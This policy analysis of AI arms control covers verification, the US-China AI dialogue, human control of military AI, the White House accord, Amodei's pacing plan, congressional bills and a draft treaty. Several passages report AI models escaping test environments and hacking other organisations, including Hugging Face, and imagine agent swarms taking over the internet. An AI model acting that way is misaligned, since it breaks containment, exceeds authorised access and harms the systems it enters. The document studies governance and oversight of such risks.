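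The test-ban negotiations of 1963 show how political the standard of proof can be. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they had no measurement that could settle whether three inspections were enough or seven were needed. The governments gave up on a complete ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed on-site inspection.

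Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that inspectors should learn only whether a country is complying, and the country should be able to check what they collected and kept. The neutron detector did roughly this for missiles, and cryptographic proofs may do it for some AI workloads. No one knows whether it can be done for a whole data centre, against a hostile state. The tools also need testing before governments negotiate a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later went into the nuclear test-ban treaty, but two decades is far too long for AI.

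Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust a sensor that the other designed alone. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, therefore discuss how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. They group the methods into proofs, oversight by people, and checks built into the infrastructure, and say they vary in maturity.

### Software that changes after the inspectors leave

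Military software is much harder to verify than large training runs. Suppose two countries agree that a human must approve every major strike. An inspector visits a missile base, reads the control software and confirms that it waits for an officer's approval. The next day, an engineer could install a version that does not wait. The update would take a few minutes, change nothing visible from outside and need no new chips. A large training run, in contrast, has to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, so inspectors have many chances to notice it.

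Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and check on later visits that the installed program still matches it. But this would show only what was installed on the day of each visit. Continuous checking would require a sealed device in every weapon, and no army is likely to let an adversary help design one, because the adversary might learn how the weapon chooses targets or find a way to switch it off.

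Even proof that a program is unaltered would not show that a country is complying. A rule that a human must approve each strike means little if the officer has two seconds to decide and always approves. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. No comparable measurements can predict whether an AI system will behave harmfully, and methods for looking inside neural networks are not yet good enough to convince all experts.

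Compliance with some related promises is easier to check. Inspectors can count launchers, and satellites can show whether a country has moved large numbers of drones to a border. After a disputed strike, a government could produce signed records of who approved it and when. It could forge or withhold them, but a refusal would at least give others some information. None of these checks would prevent a first autonomous strike by a government that had decided to break its promise.

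### The sceptics' case

Dodge and Hochberg think no agreement could be worth the risk (*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). They believe Chinese leaders want arms control because they intend to cheat and because a slowdown would help the country that is behind. They expect American companies to obey an agreement because courts enforce the law, and Chinese companies to do whatever the Communist Party wants. One model can also write a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design on the same day, they say, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They would rather the United States deny China chips, tools and talent, and develop AI as fast as possible.

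Their point about inventory is right for the use of models but much weaker for training. They say that computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", but inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, and the power experiments suggest they may be able to recognise training too. The embargo on China that Dodge and Hochberg recommend also depends on knowing where chips go. If governments can't trace hardware well enough for a treaty, they can't trace it well enough for an embargo either, although an embargo can tolerate more leaks.

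Their historical examples are mainly about enforcement. They accept that other governments knew Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty after the First World War but lacked the will to act. Better inspections would not have helped. The parties should therefore agree on the consequences of a violation in advance, as Daley also recommends. A treaty with no credible response to violations is dangerous, however good its sensors are.

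The argument about unequal obedience is harder to answer, because methods that depend on informants would catch American cheating more often than Chinese cheating. An American engineer who reports a secret project can go to a court, a journalist or Congress, while a Chinese engineer who reports one risks prison. Technical methods would reduce this imbalance, but they are the least ready, so for several years an agreement might have to rely most on the methods that favour China.

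Daley is a more sympathetic critic, and his strongest doubt is whether both countries would have a motive to accept monitoring. Monitoring suits two countries that both expect to keep developing AI and both fear surprise. If the leading country believed its small lead would become permanent, it would have no reason to give its rival any warning, and verification could not create a shared interest between them.

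Governments do not have to wait for better sensors if they are willing to accept more disruption. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power without knowing anything about its models. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a training pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and newer tools would allow the data centres to turn back on. Hidden sites would remain a danger, as under any agreement. For known sites, the main benefit of better verification is that hospitals, companies and armies could keep using the AI they already have while nobody trains anything larger.

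## What states and companies have agreed, and what is proposed

No government has yet promised to limit how capable its companies' AI models become. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the United States, they have also agreed to keep people involved in major military action. Six American companies have promised audits of their safety controls. There is no legal penalty for breaking any of these promises, and outsiders can check very few of them. Measures that would slow development have only been proposed, in essays, bills and drafts.

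### A dialogue and a hotline

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Each published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

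| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on "the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| What the channel covers | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The White House said that China had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text has only "AI". President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same technology.

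The omissions in both texts matter more than the wording. Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that nobody knows which events would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements also don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

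The channel could still be useful. Suppose AI agents escape from an American laboratory and break into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to American servers and might think it was a deliberate attack. A quick call could prevent retaliation, but only if Beijing believed the explanation, and a government that had ordered an attack would also claim it was an accident. The United States would be more convincing if it gave China enough technical detail to shut the agents out, but it might hesitate because the same detail would show how an American model hacks.

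Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel for the United States. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two countries also expected to exchange good practice for testing models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). China's foreign ministry announced separately that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). If a drone or targeting software caused the incident, the military link would probably matter more than the AI channel, because officers would have to stop the shooting.

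It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. The talks were still pending on November 17, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent and the Chinese state news agency Xinhua both described what the leaders said there about AI, but neither mentioned the dialogue meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Keeping people in military decisions

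Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AsiaOne reported. He called this result very important. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

The first version would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the second might cover only the decision to begin a campaign, after which software could pick every target.

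China's account confirms neither version. In Xinhua's report of the meeting, Xi calls for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. These are Xi's words, not a joint statement, and they don't mention weapons or military decisions. The report does present an action plan for stable relations as agreed. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that by 28 November neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

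Joe Biden and Xi set a narrower precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is also impossible to verify, but a nuclear launch is a single, recognisable act, and both governments know what they promised. The Shenzhen formula covers a much larger and vaguer set of acts.

The promise may well last, because it probably requires little change from either army. Neither wants software to start a war on its own, and the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the promise, and he is probably right. The promise will not affect competition either, because no developer has to build anything differently. The two governments could make the promise more useful by listing the acts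 it covers, starting with strikes on each other's territory and attacks on nuclear command networks.

### Talks with more countries

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but no treaty on these weapons is in force. In 2023 the convention's members told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The experts have worked on rules that would ban weapons no army could use lawfully and restrict where, when and against what armies may use the rest. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

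No single country can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons aren't binding. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for further talks, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States joined the opponents a year later.

A separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration of 20 principles. About 60 had endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul. The United States and China did not endorse the A Coruña declaration, and their absence weakens it more than any other country's. The Shenzhen understanding, though vague, involves both of them.

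### What the companies have signed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately. These tools would make it possible to slow down, but the signatories did not ask for a slowdown, which probably helps explain how people from competing companies could all sign.

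Some signatories wanted to go further. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms themselves, before the government gets involved. That partly answers the critics who complained that the industry was asking Washington to do its work for it. But Schulman was writing in a personal capacity, and the statement doesn't commit any company to anything.

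The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September, at least contains promises. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
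2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The clause about hacking responded to incidents at AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. An auditor inspecting those test environments might have found the security gaps before the models exploited them.

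The accord leaves the most important decision, how much risk a model may carry, to each company. The auditor checks whether the controls work, but a firm could set weak standards and meet them perfectly. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord's measures may eventually become law, but they create no legal duties now. Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If that board published each auditor's main findings, customers and journalists could at least punish a company that broke its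 word.

| Instrument | Who has promised | What they promised | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and channel | Both governments | To talk, and to set up a channel for incidents | Nobody outside the two governments | Nothing specified |
| Shenzhen understanding | Both governments, by the American account | To involve people in major military action | No method announced | Nothing specified |
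| REAIM declaration, 2026 | 35 states, without the United States or China | To follow 20 principles for military AI | Each state checks itself | No legal penalty |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody | Nothing, since it is a request | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Four layers of control | Outside auditors and a board committee | Embarrassment, but no legal penalty |

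### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes a plan that would go much further. He wrote it soon after the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet by infecting its computers. Pacing, as he uses the word, means giving companies enough time to make models safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm that they are, while training continues. The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order.

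The first proposal is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei wants governments to require it of the other companies.

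He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside some banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while the evaluators at Anthropic are there by invitation. Even supervisors may not use those powers in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, by the Federal Reserve's count. An evaluator who sees a dangerous training run therefore needs to be able to call someone who can stop it and who must answer by a deadline.

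In the second step, companies in democratic countries would adopt common safety standards and limit the pace of unchecked AI progress. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He also sees these companies as one side of a contest with authoritarian states. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that if the risks are as large as he believes, governance can't be limited to one coalition. The institute wants a UN process on verification, with a prominent role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attack, and a body that could restrict the most dangerous systems.

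China makes a more political version of the complaint. On 16 November a reporter asked its foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, answered that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Still, a UN body would take years to set up, and the companies nearest the frontier are mostly American, so it makes practical sense to start with them, as long as China could later sign up to the rules and they don't seem designed to defeat it.

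The third step is coordination with China and other authoritarian governments, which Amodei would pursue while keeping export controls on chips. This is the most awkward part of the plan, because he is asking Beijing to slow down alongside a country that is trying to hold China back. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in their September talks that the two countries should each play to their strengths rather than guard against each other. Since Amodei's plan would leave the controls in place, China's only reward for slowing down would be lower risk.

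### Five principles for a law

By November Amodei had turned the domestic part of the plan into an outline for American legislation. His second essay lists five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models. Amodei notes that a California law, SB 53, already contains some requirements of this kind.
2. Someone tests the models and audits the company.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the company.
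4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law paces the frontier as a whole.

The first three measures mainly produce information, and a company could comply with all of them while still developing AI as fast as it can. Only the speed limits and pacing would change how fast capabilities grow. They are also much harder to write into law, because estimates of how much AI speeds up research, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, are still too rough for enforcing a precise cap.

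A law could set a requirement that is easier to measure, such as making companies wait two months before using a new model to help build the next one. If a company would otherwise finish a model every three months, its cycle would lengthen to five. An evaluator could check the dates. But the true slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

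Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Readers who think the next generation of models is already too dangerous will find the outline too weak, since none of its five headings requires a company to stop.

### Bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

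The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval at release would do little to slow a race that increasingly takes place inside the companies, where unreleased models already help with research. A company could use its strongest model to build a stronger one without releasing it.

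The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to Amodei's outline. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if it were signed in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. That is about a year after the end of the period in which Amodei fears a swarm could take over the internet, and months before the date by which Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated.

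Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason argues that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. That is close to what Amodei wants from speed limits, so he and Sanders might end up supporting similar language, even though Amodei heads an AI company and Sanders distrusts such companies.

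Democrats take control of both houses in January, which improves the bills' chances. But Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

### A treaty to stop short of superintelligence

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from November 2025, would restrain governments as well as companies. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 20 times that many. The coalition would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Companies could keep running models they already had.

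The draft would let members respond to a forbidden project with "protective actions", from sanctions up to disabling the project. This resembles the threat in the MAIM proposal but improves on it, because all members would have agreed in advance which projects are forbidden and inspectors would gather the evidence. But a government would also have to accept that its allies might lawfully sabotage one of its own laboratories.

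Most countries would gain from such a treaty if superintelligence is as dangerous as the draft's sponsors believe. The United States and China would have to give up the most, and neither government has shown any interest. Compliance with the research ban would also be harder to check than the number of chips, because a mathematician needs only a laptop to write down a new training method.

### What would be left to compete on

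Companies could still compete under all these proposals, though some would leave little room for competing on capability.

| Proposal | Who would have to comply | What companies could still compete on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Frontier companies, once a government requires it | Everything, including raw capability |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies in democratic countries | Capability up to a common speed, price, reliability and products |
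| Coordination that includes China | Leading companies in both countries | The same, against Chinese rivals under similar limits |
| MONITOR Act | Companies that release advanced models | Capability, but with release dates that depend on approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Capability up to any limit on growth, and avoiding costly accidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers under American law | Products built on permitted systems |
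| Draft treaty | Developers in every member state | Price, products and cheaper running of existing models |

Under a common speed limit on AI development, companies could still compete in worthwhile ways on price and products. Most customers want a model that books the right flight or doesn't invent a legal case, and today's models have plenty of room to improve there. Investors would lose more than customers, because they have paid for enormous data centres partly in the hope that one company will pull far ahead, which the limit is meant to prevent.

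Limits would also change what safety-focused developers contribute. Anthropic stays at the frontier partly so that a careful company has influence there. That reason would be much weaker if the law required every company to be careful, and Anthropic would then differ from its competitors mainly in having unusually good safety research.

### Competition law

A voluntary pact among companies could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and rivals who agree to release weaker or later products are restricting what customers can buy. Good motives may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court held that a defendant can't justify such an agreement by arguing that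 competition itself is harmful.

Antitrust law leaves companies several options. Each can decide on its own to slow down, and they can lobby together for a law. They can also write technical standards for testing and containment together, as long as they don't use the meetings to coordinate prices or release dates. If a regulator limits the pace of development, companies that comply are following the law rather than a private agreement.

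The government can also approve cooperation directly. Under the Defense Production Act, it can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust claims. Pete Hegseth threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic supply the Pentagon. Because companies can seek government approval, antitrust law is a good reason not to arrange a slowdown in private, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. It also protects the public from companies that might use "safety" as a cover for dividing up a market.

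### Do the rules protect the leaders?

Critics such as Dave Karpf suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit themselves. Compliance has fixed costs, which burden small firms most. If auditors and evaluators cost a developer $50 million a year, that would be about 0.5% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but it could put a start-up out of business. Lawmakers can avoid most of the burden on small firms by applying the rules only to developers whose compute or spending exceeds a high threshold.

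Speed limits are a better test of whom a rule protects, because different designs favor different companies. If the law limits how fast each company may improve, a firm that is three months behind stays three months behind, which benefits whoever is first. If the law instead sets a ceiling on capability and raises it on a schedule, followers can catch up while the leader waits. Anthropic would show more about its motives by supporting a ceiling than by supporting a limit on the rate of improvement. A ceiling also has a disadvantage, because more companies would reach the frontier together and each would be ready to accelerate if the rule lapsed.

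Karpf's suspicion is a good reason for legislators to take technical advice from people who don't own shares in the companies, but it isn't a reason to reject a rule that would work. Airlines and drug companies also benefit when regulation keeps careless competitors out, and so do passengers and patients.

### Trump's refusal and Xi's invitation

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow any rule that controlled or stifled AI. News agencies differ on what he opposed. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him rejecting "robust regulation", while Anadolu Agency's report of the same speech (2026) has "globalist regulation". Rejecting robust regulation would rule out a strong American law, while rejecting globalist regulation would rule out only rules from outside the United States. He also called AI "almost completely good"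 but said its bad elements needed very careful management.

Trump's actions fit the narrower version somewhat better. He has refused to impose new legal duties on American companies, but he has agreed to an incident channel with China and, if Bessent is right, a limit on military use. He evidently accepts a deal between two leaders that leaves American companies alone, but an agreement on pacing would restrict them. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Supporters of pacing would have to persuade him that a matching Chinese limit protects that lead, or wait for another president.

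Xi sounds more willing than Trump to cooperate on AI risks. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), and Xi asked for coordination on risks at both autumn meetings. The two leaders are closer on pacing than Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests by presenting them as opposites. Xi has called for human control and for preventing misuse, but he has not offered to limit the training of Chinese models in his reported remarks. He told the same summit that AI was one of "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged countries to adopt it more widely.

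The country that is behind also has little to lose by talking about cooperation. If both sides slowed down, China would give up less than the United States, which is ahead, and if Washington refused, Beijing would look like the responsible power. Xi may still be sincere, and American negotiators could test this by proposing something specific, such as a common definition of a reportable incident or a joint test of power sensors at one data centre in each country.

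### If only one side complied

Many American officials would expect China to sign an agreement and cheat. Chinese officials also have reasons to doubt the United States. The new American rule on renting out chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next president could also abandon an understanding that is recorded only in an interview with a treasury secretary.

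Small, reversible steps would make this fear less of an obstacle. American companies could work at half speed for a month while the US government waited to see whether China did the same. If China carried on at full speed, the 93-day lead that Sebastian Raschka measured would shrink by about 15 days, or a sixth, and the American companies could return to full speed. If China did slow down, both governments could try a longer period.

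Public benchmark scores would not reveal a slowdown that short, so each side would have to show the other different evidence, such as power readings from its largest data centres. Companies would also need to know that the limit applied to all of them, so a trial like this needs government backing even if every company is willing.

Gradual steps work less well for military promises. A general who keeps an officer in charge of a missile launch loses little if the enemy doesn't do the same, because the officer can still order a launch in response. In defence against a large drone swarm, a few seconds of human hesitation could lose a ship, so no commander would keep a human in control for a month to see whether the other side did too. A government that fears one-sided compliance therefore has most reason to drop human controls in fast exchanges of fire, where a software mistake could start a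 war.
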